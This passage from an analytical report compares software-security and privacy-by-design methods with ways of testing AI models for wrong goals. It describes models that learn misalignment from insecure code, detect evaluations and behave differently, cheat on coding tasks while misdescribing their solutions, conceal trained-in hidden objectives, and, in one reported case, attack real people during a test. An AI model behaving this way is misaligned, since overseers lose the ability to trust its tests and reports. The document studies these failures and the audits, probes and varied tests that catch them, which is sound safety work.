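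The method does not provide a way to detect a wrong goal either. It shows the engineer that passing the tests is a poor measure of success, but not which other measure would be good enough. Twenty new orders would expose a table of twenty prices, but they might not expose an agent that had learned a pricing rule which fails only for parcels sent abroad, unless the engineer thought to include such an order. Similarly, Carlucci and colleagues sensibly require the company to detect when an agent's abilities exceed its safeguards, but someone still has to invent a way to do this.

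Barrett and colleagues say that they do not attempt to solve alignment and that they know of no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, that is guaranteed to find every hazard. Carlucci and colleagues add that different analysts would plausibly identify different hazards from the same sources, as the two automotive teams did with threats.

### Lists of agent failures

A team that cannot rely on thinking up failures itself can start from a published list. One such list is *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025), written by members of the Microsoft team that attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures that are new with agents from those that already existed in other AI systems. The safety category can include failures that involve no attacker, such as an agent misinterpreting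 its instructions.

One of their safety failures, in which an agent puts its objective ahead of its users' safety, comes close to a wrong goal. That agent still has the objective people gave it but pursues it too single-mindedly, whereas the coding agent has a different objective from the one the engineer gave it.

Other lists, including the Australian Signals Directorate's, do name goal misalignment. An entry like this at least makes a team discuss the subject. But the team can't use it to find out which goal its own agent has learned, so the result may be no more useful than "the phone can be hacked". These lists also include only failures that somebody has already observed or imagined.

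### Insecure code and unexpected behavior

In early 2025, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported a failure that very few people would have put on a list of threats. The researchers further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples of programming help. In each example, a user asked for code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples referred to misalignment or to anything outside programming.

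As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and it did so more than 80 percent of the time on similar requests. But in conversations that had nothing to do with code, it also sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or praised notorious dictators. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. The lower figure better indicates how widespread the behavior was, because the researchers chose the eight questions partly for being revealing.

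They also trained two kinds of models for comparison, and neither became misaligned. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure answers, but the users' requests explained that they needed insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to cause the change. The model seems to have become misaligned because the answers, without the explanation, looked like the work of someone willing to harm the user.

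This is a problem for methods that inspect training data for known flaws, because a static analysis tool would find the same vulnerabilities in both sets of answers, although only one set produced a broadly misaligned model. A team applying STRIDE would treat the training data as a data store and consider whether someone might tamper with it. The team might well conclude that insecure examples would produce insecure code, but it would have had little reason to predict the model's opinions about enslaving humans.

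Specialists did not predict Betley and colleagues' results either. Before releasing them, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental outcomes that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real outcomes as highly surprising. This is better evidence than Betley and colleagues' own surprise, since people easily convince themselves afterwards that they had expected a result. It is still only one finding, and Betley and colleagues presumably ran the survey because they already suspected that the finding was unusual.

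Later work showed that the effect was not limited to code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for dangerous sports. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) looked for a cause inside the model and identified patterns of internal activity that resembled characters, or "personas". One associated with toxic characters most strongly predicted the misaligned behavior. Anthropic later found that a model can also become broadly misaligned after it learns to hack rewards in training, which makes the coding agent's shortcut more worrying than a few wrong shipping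 costs alone would.

Since then, a team that trains a model on a narrow task has had a reason to check the model's behavior on unrelated subjects. The check is simple. Betley and colleagues found much of the problem by asking short, open questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. A team that started from the harm could have included such questions without foreseeing that insecure code would be the cause. These questions would not have been enough for a version that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. That version gave misaligned answers to about half of the selected questions when the trigger was present, but to fewer than one in a thousand when it was absent.

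## What privacy by design changed

Android's engineers could prevent memory errors because they could state exactly what a program must never do with memory. Privacy is harder to specify, since a program can work as designed, keep every attacker out and still collect information that its users would not want it to have. Privacy by design is a closer precedent for alignment than memory safety, because developers have to build in a broad value rather than just avoid a list of known flaws.

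### Seven principles and an article of law

Ann Cavoukian, the information and privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, proposed privacy by design in the 1990s. She later set it out in seven principles:

1. Prevent privacy problems instead of repairing them afterwards.
2. Make privacy the default setting.
3. Embed privacy in the design instead of adding it later.
4. Keep full functionality, without trading privacy against other aims.
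5. Protect data from collection to deletion.
6. Keep practices visible, so that outsiders can verify them.
7. Respect users and put their interests first.

A tester can check the second principle by opening a settings page, but most of the others do not specify what a particular program should do. The fourth also does not address a common conflict, since a company that sells targeted advertising may well earn less if it collects less data.

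The European Union made a version of privacy by design compulsory in Article 25 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The article covers "controllers", the organizations that decide why and how to use personal data. They must take appropriate measures to implement principles such as data minimization (using no more data than a purpose needs), both when they plan how to process data and while they process it. By default, they may process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This rule covers how much they collect, how they use it, how long they keep it and who can see it. Which measures are appropriate depends on the available technology, the cost, the context and the risks to people.

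### How regulators used Article 25

Critics thought this wording was too vague to enforce. Michelakaki and Barros Vale (2023) tested that belief in *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default*, a report for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum. They reviewed 92 cases up to March 2023 (10 court rulings and 82 decisions by national regulators) and concluded that the article is "capable of real bite".

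One of the largest cases concerned Instagram. Children who switched to a business account had to show extra contact details on their profiles, and new business accounts were public by default. The Irish regulator fined Facebook's Irish company €405 million, including €75 million for breaches of Article 25. Facebook had restricted direct messages to minors, but the regulator objected that such measures dealt with problems after they arose instead of preventing them.

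Regulators disagree about whether they can act before anything has gone wrong. The Austrian regulator rejected a citizen's complaint about a public repository because he could not show that anyone had improperly seen his data. In Finland, a company asked clients for health data it had no legal basis to process, but received only a warning because it had not yet collected any. But the Belgian and Italian regulators have ruled that Article 25 can apply before any processing takes place. A duty to prevent harm is much less useful if regulators wait for harm before enforcing it, and with a dangerous AI model that delay could do far more damage.

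A company can follow a sensible process and still miss the failure that occurs, as a waste management company in Poland did. It had a list of addresses where people were in quarantine. The company considered theft by employees in its risk assessment, so it trained its staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and installed alarms and encryption. The list still reached people who should not have seen it. The regulator found that the company had not considered leaks by employees with permission to use the list, who might leave a printout on a desk or share a photograph of it.

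Regulators also found it easier to recognize inadequate measures than to define adequate ones. The Italian authority ruled that TikTok's methods of keeping young children off its platform were inadequate, but gave no specific guidance on what would be adequate. The law's wording is still debated. In *If it ain't broke, don't fix it*, published in January 2026, Kloza, Drechsler and colleagues consider the GDPR solid overall but include data protection by design among ten provisions they would amend.

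The national fines that Michelakaki and Barros Vale list add up to about €772 million, and Ireland imposed 87 percent of that amount in four decisions. The total includes penalties for other breaches, as in the Instagram case, and does not measure whether privacy improved.

### What engineers did with the law

For *Implementing GDPR*, Zhang, Ebbers and Martin (2024) interviewed nine experts from seven companies six years after enforcement began. The experts said that companies had become more cautious but were not collecting less data. They attributed the caution to the market and users as well as to regulation. Companies might have collected even more data without the law, and nine interviews cannot show whether they would have. Still, data minimization is one of the law's central principles, so its supporters would have hoped for a clearer effect.

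Part of the difficulty is turning legal language into something an engineer can build. Kosenkov, Zabardast and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy by Design*, interviewed twelve practitioners at eight companies, and only one of them used a dedicated tool for this. The others improvised with checklists, contract terms, general security practice and conversations with lawyers. In nearly the reverse of privacy by design, one project manager's team built its system without thinking about the GDPR and discovered further requirements only when it later documented where the personal data went.

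Researchers have not agreed on a translation either. In five earlier studies that Kosenkov and colleagues compared, the number of requirements ranged from 5 to 13. Some treated users' consent as a requirement, one as a software component, and another as both.

Kosenkov and colleagues propose that engineers mark up the text of the law and trace each requirement and each part of the software back to a passage in it. Their list has 15 requirements. Several are fairly concrete, such as deleting data on time, but "processing fairness" and "appropriate measures" are not. An engineer can trace these two to the right article and still not know when the software satisfies them. An AI developer who traced "be helpful and harmless" through every document in a project would have the same problem.

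Some practitioners substitute a more familiar problem for privacy. *Privacy in ERP Systems* (Pang, Labunets and Gadyatskaya, 2025) reports interviews with sixteen people at a consultancy that sets up business management software. Some developers had never heard of privacy by design. Developers and consultants often treated privacy as a security problem, and some assumed that a product was compliant because its vendor had certified it. One developer asked customers for test files and received real payroll data instead. The study covers a single company, but its volunteers may have cared more about privacy than their colleagues did. A company could make the same substitution with AI by restricting a model's access and assuming that this dealt with the model's goals.

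### Good advice and paper compliance

Schwartz (2012) describes a review of ten privacy incidents at Google and Facebook by the law scholar Ira Rubinstein and the computer scientist Nathan Good. They asked whether known principles of privacy engineering and usability could have prevented the incidents, and concluded that all ten might have been avoidable. They also concluded that the main obstacle was competing business interests, not a lack of design guidelines. Their method makes incidents look avoidable, because anyone who already knows how a product failed can pick the principle that would have helped. It does not show how many of the ten a team would have foreseen.

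Ari Waldman, a law professor, thinks the processes themselves can become a substitute for privacy. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) draws on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and executives at companies that sell compliance tools, and applies a theory that the sociologist Lauren Edelman developed from US workplace discrimination law. In this theory, a vague rule leaves a company's own staff to decide what compliance means. They tend to treat the rule as a legal risk to the company and respond with training courses, audits and records. Courts and regulators then come to accept these as evidence that the company has obeyed the law, whether or not customers have more privacy.

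Al Gidari, a lawyer who had represented Google in a federal investigation, rejected this conclusion in Axios' *Privacy smokescreen* (2019). He said that internal assessments work well because people can lose their jobs or face prosecution if they fail, and that nobody could formally audit dozens of products regularly. His experience is relevant, though he had ties to the industry. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove wrote on his TeachPrivacy blog that many privacy laws and company programs are generally good but have significant shortcomings. Others argue that vague terms become clearer as regulators issue guidance. Waldman replies that companies can establish their own interpretation long before a court rules.

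The later fines count against the strongest version of Waldman's argument, because regulators looked past companies' paperwork in cases such as Instagram's. But they could do this partly because anyone could see that a child's telephone number was public. A reviewer who receives a thorough threat model and good test results for an AI model cannot tell as easily whether the model's goal is wrong. AI companies that copy the SDL therefore run a greater risk of producing documents that nobody can check against the facts.

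### Differential privacy

Privacy researchers turned one part of this broad value into a provable property. Rubinstein and Good's *The trouble with Article 25 and how to fix it* distinguishes "soft" privacy engineering, which helps people make good decisions about organizations they have to trust, from "hard" privacy engineering, which uses cryptography to avoid relying on trust. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, also gives a mathematical guarantee instead of a promise. It limits how much anyone can learn about a person from the inclusion of that person's data in a published result.

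Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset and produces a result, with some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one person's data can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε (epsilon) is 0, the data has no effect, and the result is useless. A larger ε allows more accurate results but reveals more.

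For example, suppose an employer asks 1,000 workers whether they have ever taken drugs at work. Each worker secretly tosses two coins, gives a false answer if both land heads, and otherwise tells the truth. A worker who has taken drugs says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so

ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

If a manager thought there was a 10 percent chance that a certain worker had taken drugs, a "yes" would raise that chance only to 25 percent. The employer can still estimate how many workers have taken drugs. If the share is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.25 + 0.5p, so 400 "yes" answers from 1,000 workers suggest that p is about 30 percent. The randomness makes this estimate less precise, with a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points instead of the 1.4 that direct, truthful answers would give.

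The definition also shows how much repeated questions weaken the protection. If the employer asks the question five times, with new coin tosses each time, ε rises to about 5.5. Five "yes" answers would raise the manager's suspicion from 10 percent to 96 percent.

The limit behind these figures holds whatever the manager already knows about the worker. A mathematician can verify it from the procedure alone, without listing possible attacks, so it is much closer to a compiler's guarantee than to a list of threats.

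The definition achieves this by leaving out most of what people mean by privacy. It does not specify what ε is acceptable or whether an employer should ask about drugs. It also does not prevent conclusions about groups. If the survey suggests that most of the night shift takes drugs, even a night worker who refused to answer will come under suspicion. The definition would not have helped the children on Instagram, because the service displayed their contact details on purpose.

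Engineers can also train an AI model with differential privacy, by limiting how much each training example can change the parameters and adding random noise. This guarantees a limit on how much any single example can influence the finished model, and engineers don't have to interpret the parameters to know that it holds. Alignment researchers would like a similar guarantee about a model's goals, but differential privacy doesn't provide one. The CoinRun agent could have been trained this way and still learned to run right, because running right led to the coin in thousands of levels and no single level had much influence.

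### What a definition for goals would have to state

An equivalent definition for a model's goals would have to specify which situations it covers, which actions are wrong in each of them, and how often the model may take one. It might look like this, where C is the set of situations, W(s) is the set of wrong actions in situation s, and δ (delta) is the highest acceptable probability:

For every s in C, Pr[M(s) ∈ W(s)] ≤ δ

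The inequality is easy to fill in for CoinRun but harder to check. C could be every level the game can generate with the coin within reach, W(s) could be finishing without the coin, and δ could be 1 percent. If an agent succeeded in 299 randomly chosen levels in a row, a tester could be 95 percent confident that it fails in less than 1 percent of levels overall. But the agent might still fail every time in a few unusual levels, which the inequality does not allow.

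Nobody can specify C or W(s) for a general-purpose model, because developers cannot foresee every situation and people disagree about which actions are wrong. Data protection regulators have the same difficulty defining "appropriate measures", but they can decide what the term requires case by case, after the event.

Even with a complete definition, developers would still have to prove that a model meets it. The designer of the drug survey chose the coin tosses and so knows the probabilities, but AI developers have no comparable way to calculate what a large model will do in every situation. Some researchers would also want the definition to cover the model's goal, which nobody can yet identify reliably from its parameters. For these reasons, researchers have not agreed on a definition.

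They could instead follow the example of differential privacy and define a narrower property, such as that a model behaves almost the same whether or not a task contains signs of a test. The inequality for differential privacy could express this, with D and D′ as two versions of a task that differ only in those signs. A model that behaved badly in both versions would satisfy the inequality, so satisfying it would not guarantee a good goal, but it would make test results a better guide to behavior in real use. Engineers would still have to write pairs of tasks with no other differences, and a model might detect a difference they had missed.

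## Whether tests can find a fault that the model hides

Almost every security test relies on the program behaving the same way whether or not someone is testing it. If a fuzz test crashes a program with a 300-letter name, an attacker who sends that name will crash it too. Testers may never think of the input that exposes a fault, but the program does nothing to hide the fault from them. Release reviewers can therefore treat clean test results as evidence about the product that customers will use. A model that recognizes tests can behave differently during them, as a few ordinary programs did long before language models existed.

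### Programs that hid something

Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with engine software that recognized the official emissions test. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, and its steering wheel hardly moves. When the software detected conditions like these, it ran the emission controls in full. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

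Regulators could not have found the difference between laboratory and road emissions by repeating the laboratory test. Researchers at West Virginia University found it in 2013, when they fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on public roads. The BMW mostly kept to the emissions limit, while one Volkswagen exceeded it by a factor of 15 to 35 and the other by a factor of 5 to 20, although both Volkswagens passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems until September 2015, when regulators' refusal to approve its next models led it to admit what the software did.

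Other researchers later found the code itself. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a static analysis tool that searches engine software for this kind of test detection. The tool flagged more than 400 of the roughly 900 versions the researchers had collected. The search was much easier because they already knew what the code was supposed to recognize.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a program that defeats code review. He altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. He also made it add both alterations to the new compiler whenever it compiled its own source code. He could then delete the alterations from the source code, because the compiler he had already built would keep passing them on. A reviewer who read every line of source code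 for both programs would have found nothing wrong, and testers would rarely have guessed the password.

Thompson revealed the trick himself, but *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (David Wheeler, 2005) explains how an outsider could catch it. The outsider compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the source code fully describes the suspect compiler, the final version should match that compiler bit for bit. A difference suggests that the suspect compiler contains something its source code does not. The check works as long as the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick.

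Wheeler's method needs source code that specifies what the program should do. A model's goal has no source code, and two training runs on the same data can produce different weights even when nothing has gone wrong. The road test has a closer counterpart in testing a model under conditions it cannot distinguish from real use. But Volkswagen's software looked for a fixed set of signs that someone had chosen, whereas a model can suspect a test without relying on such a list. Apollo Research (2026) regards evaluation awareness as a by-product of a general ability to reason about their circumstances, which models develop in training because it can help them pursue goals.

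### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose a model fails in a share p of the cases it meets. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 3,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 percent. A service that handles a million tasks a day could still have up to about 1,000 failures a day.

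Now suppose the model suspected it was being tested in 96 percent of those cases, and that its suspicion would have made it behave well whatever its goal. Only the other 4 percent, or 120 tests, provide evidence about real use. The bound rises to 3/120, or about 2.5 percent, which would allow up to 25,000 failures a day. The team would need 75,000 tests in all to bring the bound back to 0.1 percent.

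This depends above all on the assumption that suspicion prevents every failure. A model can suspect a test and still do exactly what it would have done anyway. Let r be the failure rate in suspected tests divided by the failure rate in the others. The bound on failures in unsuspected cases is then roughly

p ≈ 3 / (120 + 2,880r)

| Effect of suspicion on failures | r | Upper bound after 3,000 clean tests |
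|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1 | 0.1% |
| Prevents half of them | 0.5 | 0.19% |
| Prevents four-fifths | 0.2 | 0.43% |
| Prevents all of them | 0 | 2.5% |

If a model suspects nearly every test and suspicion halves its failures, the bound only doubles. A developer who knows that a model is often suspicious therefore still needs to find out how much suspicion changes how often it fails.

The other assumptions can fail too. The tests have to resemble real use and be independent. If 3,000 tests are small variations on 30 scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, which would put the bound near 10 percent. Graders have to recognize every failure. Someone also has to know which 120 tests the model did not suspect were tests, and these may be atypical, for instance dull tasks that gave it little opportunity to misbehave.

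### How often models suspect a test

The figure of 96 percent comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before their release. UK AISI published its findings in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on them, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96 percent of the runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it. A run counts toward the 96 percent even if Mythos 5.2 decided that the task was real. The bound of 2.5 percent, which treats all those runs as worthless, is therefore pessimistic.

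In November, Anthropic used a stricter measure in its system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity searched each transcript of an automated audit for signs that the model was aware of being tested, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more as 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. Discarding 43 percent of 3,000 clean tests and counting the rest in full would give a bound of about 0.18 percent.

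cheema points out that the system card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behavior. A high score might mean that the model gave up a plan to cheat, or only that it took extra care over an answer that would have been acceptable anyway. Under Anthropic's guidelines, its models may say that they suspect a test, but they should behave the same way whether or not they suspect one.

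A model can suspect that it is being tested without writing so. Interpretability tools, which researchers use to read a model's internal activity, indicated that the earlier Claude Mythos Preview did this in about 29 percent of transcripts, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness of being tested into words. Such suspicion seems to reflect real differences between tests and normal use. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, a newsletter article, reports unspoken suspicion in 16 percent of safety tests and 26 percent of coding benchmarks, but in less than 1 percent of normal use. The problem would be smaller if a model were equally suspicious everywhere, because its tests would then resemble its real work.

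Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. UK AISI built a tool that simulates the setting in which a company would use a model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did little better than chance when asked to tell runs from this tool apart from records of real use. But all four are considerably older than Mythos 5.2, so the result may not hold for current models.

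### Whether suspicion changes what a model does

The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports such an experiment, using a task that tempts a coding model to take a forbidden shortcut. Some runs included an added line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

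In the table's terms, Fable 5.2 had an r of about 0.2, so 3,000 clean tests would give a bound of roughly 0.4 percent. Fable 5.1 had an r of about 0.93, so its bound would stay close to 0.1 percent. These numbers come from one task, which peralice chose because the added line seemed especially telling, and the study took only a couple of days. Telling a model about a test is also different from letting it work this out. Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some runs without the line, in which case the true effect is larger. It may also have read the line as a hint about which solutions the user would accept, which would be a fairly innocent reason to stop cheating.

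The same study shows how easily a reviewer can miss cheating. On a wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, a third as often as Opus 5.5. When peralice first skimmed the runs that the automatic graders had marked as cheating, the graders seemed wrong, because the model's descriptions of its solutions looked honest. On closer reading, peralice found small but important differences between the numbers in the descriptions and those in the code.

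Researchers can also directly reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested, using a technique called steering. They record the model's internal activity while it reads descriptions of tests and descriptions of real use. The average difference in activity is a pattern associated with being in a test, and they subtract that pattern while the model works on a task. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, though generally no more than older Claude models did without steering. Anthropic found that steering made Mythos Preview behave slightly worse. Steering increased deception more sharply in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models.

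These experiments are better evidence than a count of suspicious transcripts because researchers keep the task the same and try to change only the model's awareness of being tested. However, the pattern they subtract may also carry other information, such as a general sense that a request is strange. Without that sense, the model might behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. Researchers can partly check for this by subtracting random patterns of the same strength and comparing the results.

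Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports that Mythos Preview took more dangerous actions when Anthropic's researchers led it to believe it was in an evaluation. One plausible reason is that harm seems not to matter in a simulation. If suspicion doubled the failure rate, r would be 2, and 3,000 clean tests would give a bound of about 0.05 percent, lower than if the model had suspected nothing.

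In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software that others would use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its belief that nobody was real therefore does not fully explain what it did.

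Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation was responsible. UK AISI also ran a test in which models did safety research for an imaginary AI company. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage the work, but the institute could not rule out that they had recognized the evaluation.

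### Auditing a model with a planted goal

If a model's behavior in tests may mislead, investigators can examine its internal workings and training data. The best-known trial of this is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden goal and then had other people look for it.

The goal was to get high scores from the reward models that rate answers in training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit most of these biases. It also exploited some of the others, which it had seen only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general goal and not just a set of specific behaviors. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the goal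 when someone asked.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the goal was. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three identified the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, as an ordinary customer would, and did not identify the goal.

The successful teams combined several methods. They searched the training data for suspicious material, tried to provoke revealing answers from the model, and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate patterns, many of which correspond to a recognizable subject. If a pattern associated with the biases of reward models is active while the model writes a cake recipe, an investigator has reason to look into reward models.

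The result suggests that access matters, but only one team lacked it. If one of the four teams was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The finding is still relevant to how companies arrange outside reviews, because outsiders often get little more access than that team had. Apollo Research argues that evaluation awareness is a reason to give evaluators access to the inside of a model.

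Access to the training data may have helped more in this experiment than it would in practice. The researchers had included documents that described the biases in plain language. When a model learns a wrong goal by accident, its training data probably contains no description of that goal.

### Automated audits and probes

Human teams are too slow and expensive to examine every version of a model, so AI companies have begun to automate the work. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes several auditing agents built by Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic. One agent, given the model with the hidden goal, identified the goal in 13 percent of attempts. When the researchers ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine the findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. A different agent looked for odd behavior by holding many short conversations, and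 found 7 of 10 behaviors that the researchers had planted in other models.

A clean result from a weak audit should change a company's estimate of the chance that its model has a hidden goal very little. Suppose the company starts with an estimate of 10 percent, a figure invented for illustration. If the audit would find such a goal 42 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 6 percent. With a detection rate of 13 percent, the estimate falls only to about 9 percent.

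In 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues published *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behavior, so that researchers could compare auditing methods on the same cases. The models do not disclose the behavior when asked. Some tools worked well by themselves but gave an auditing agent little help, apparently because the agent could not use their output effectively. The most useful tools used other models to write a wide variety of questions for the model being audited. Tools that examine a model's internals could help, but they were not generally more effective than good questioning.

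OpenAI uses auditing agents too, along with fixed tests and monitoring during training and internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). An auditing agent still tests the model by questioning it, so the model may recognize the audit. Tools that read the model's internal activity depend less on its cooperation.

The simplest of these tools is a linear probe, a formula that turns a model's internal activity into a single score. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built one by comparing a Llama model's activity under instructions to be honest with its activity under instructions to be dishonest. They then tested the probe in more realistic cases, such as a simulated trader that hides insider trading. When the threshold was set to flag 1 percent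 of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers.

The probe's recall is excellent, but its precision depends on how rare deception is. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than 1 percent of the answers it flagged would be deceptive. A company could use the probe to choose which transcripts to review more closely, but not to conclude that a model is deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered its performance too weak for a robust defense.

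Readings of a model's internals also need interpretation. Anthropic concluded from such readings that Mythos 5 was aware, as it took some of its reckless actions, that they were transgressive. This counts against the explanation that the model simply misunderstood its instructions, but it does not show which goal the model was pursuing.

These methods may also become less effective as models improve. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities about how audits, monitoring and investigations could weaken. *AI Deception* lists models learning to manipulate interpretability tools as one of the field's main unsolved problems. Software vulnerabilities do not adapt in this way, which is one reason Microsoft could keep using its scanning tools for years.

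### What a planted fault can show

Nearly all the detection rates above come from faults that researchers planted, because otherwise nobody would know the right answer. Software testers have used the same approach for decades under the name of error seeding. They plant some bugs, let colleagues search the program and use the results to estimate how many real bugs remain. For example, if the colleagues find 7 of 10 planted bugs and 14 real ones, the estimated total of real bugs is

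14 × 10/7 = 20

so about 6 are still missing. With only 10 planted bugs, the detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 35 and 93 percent, which would put the total between 15 and 40. The estimate also assumes that the planted bugs are as hard to find as the real ones.

This last assumption is the main difficulty with AI models. A planted goal usually comes from a short, specialized round of training at the end, whereas an accidental one could develop gradually throughout training and leave fewer distinct traces. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models that had learned a planted behavior from invented documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples. If detection rates differ between two ways of planting the same behavior, they may differ even more for a fault that nobody planted.

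A wrong goal that a model picked up by accident could also be easier to find than one trained in deliberately. Marks and colleagues trained their model to conceal its goal, whereas a model with an accidental one might be much worse at concealment or might not attempt it. For example, the models that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code revealed their misalignment in answers to simple questions.

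Auditors in these experiments also know that there is something to find, so they keep looking until they have an answer. A company that audits a new model has to decide whether an odd result is a sign of a hidden goal or one of the many odd things that models do. Experiments could measure how well auditors make this distinction by including models with no planted fault and counting how often auditors report one. Without that number, a high detection rate may only mean that the auditors report faults too readily.

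Planted faults are therefore useful for ranking methods and exposing bad ones. An audit that cannot find a goal its designers planted probably shouldn't be trusted to find an unknown one. But a company cannot apply the 42 percent from Anthropic's experiment to its own model. The calculation above did so only as an illustration.

### Wrong goals that nothing hides

Many wrong goals can be found without an audit. The coin agent concealed nothing, and it passed its original tests only because the coin was always in the same place. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed its wrong goal. After 3,000 successes with the coin at the right-hand end, the 0.1 percent bound would be correct for levels like those but would not apply to any others.

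Ten varied tests would almost certainly have revealed a problem that thousands of uniform tests could not. The standard agent got the coin in about 59 percent of altered levels, so its chance of getting the coin in ten altered levels in a row was 0.59¹⁰, or about 0.5 percent.

To find goal misgeneralization, testers can largely rely on the old software testing rule of varying everything that might matter. They can improve their chances of including the right variation by generating test conditions automatically or drawing them from records of real use.

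Varying the tests is less effective against deception. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may also behave well in a thousand different tests if it suspects them all. Testers have to make the tests hard to distinguish from real use, reduce the model's awareness that it is being tested, or examine its internal activity and training data. Each of these methods has worked in some experiments, but nobody knows how often any of them would detect a fault that a capable model acquired by accident and hides.

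Developers cannot always tell which kind of fault they face, because a capable model might first learn a wrong goal by misgeneralization and then hide it. It makes sense to begin with varied tests, which require few resources and will expose any model that fails openly. A model that passes them could have the right goal, a wrong one that the tests failed to bring out, or a wrong one that it conceals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the last two possibilities separately among its limitations. Misalignment might appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than the company expects, and evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believes.

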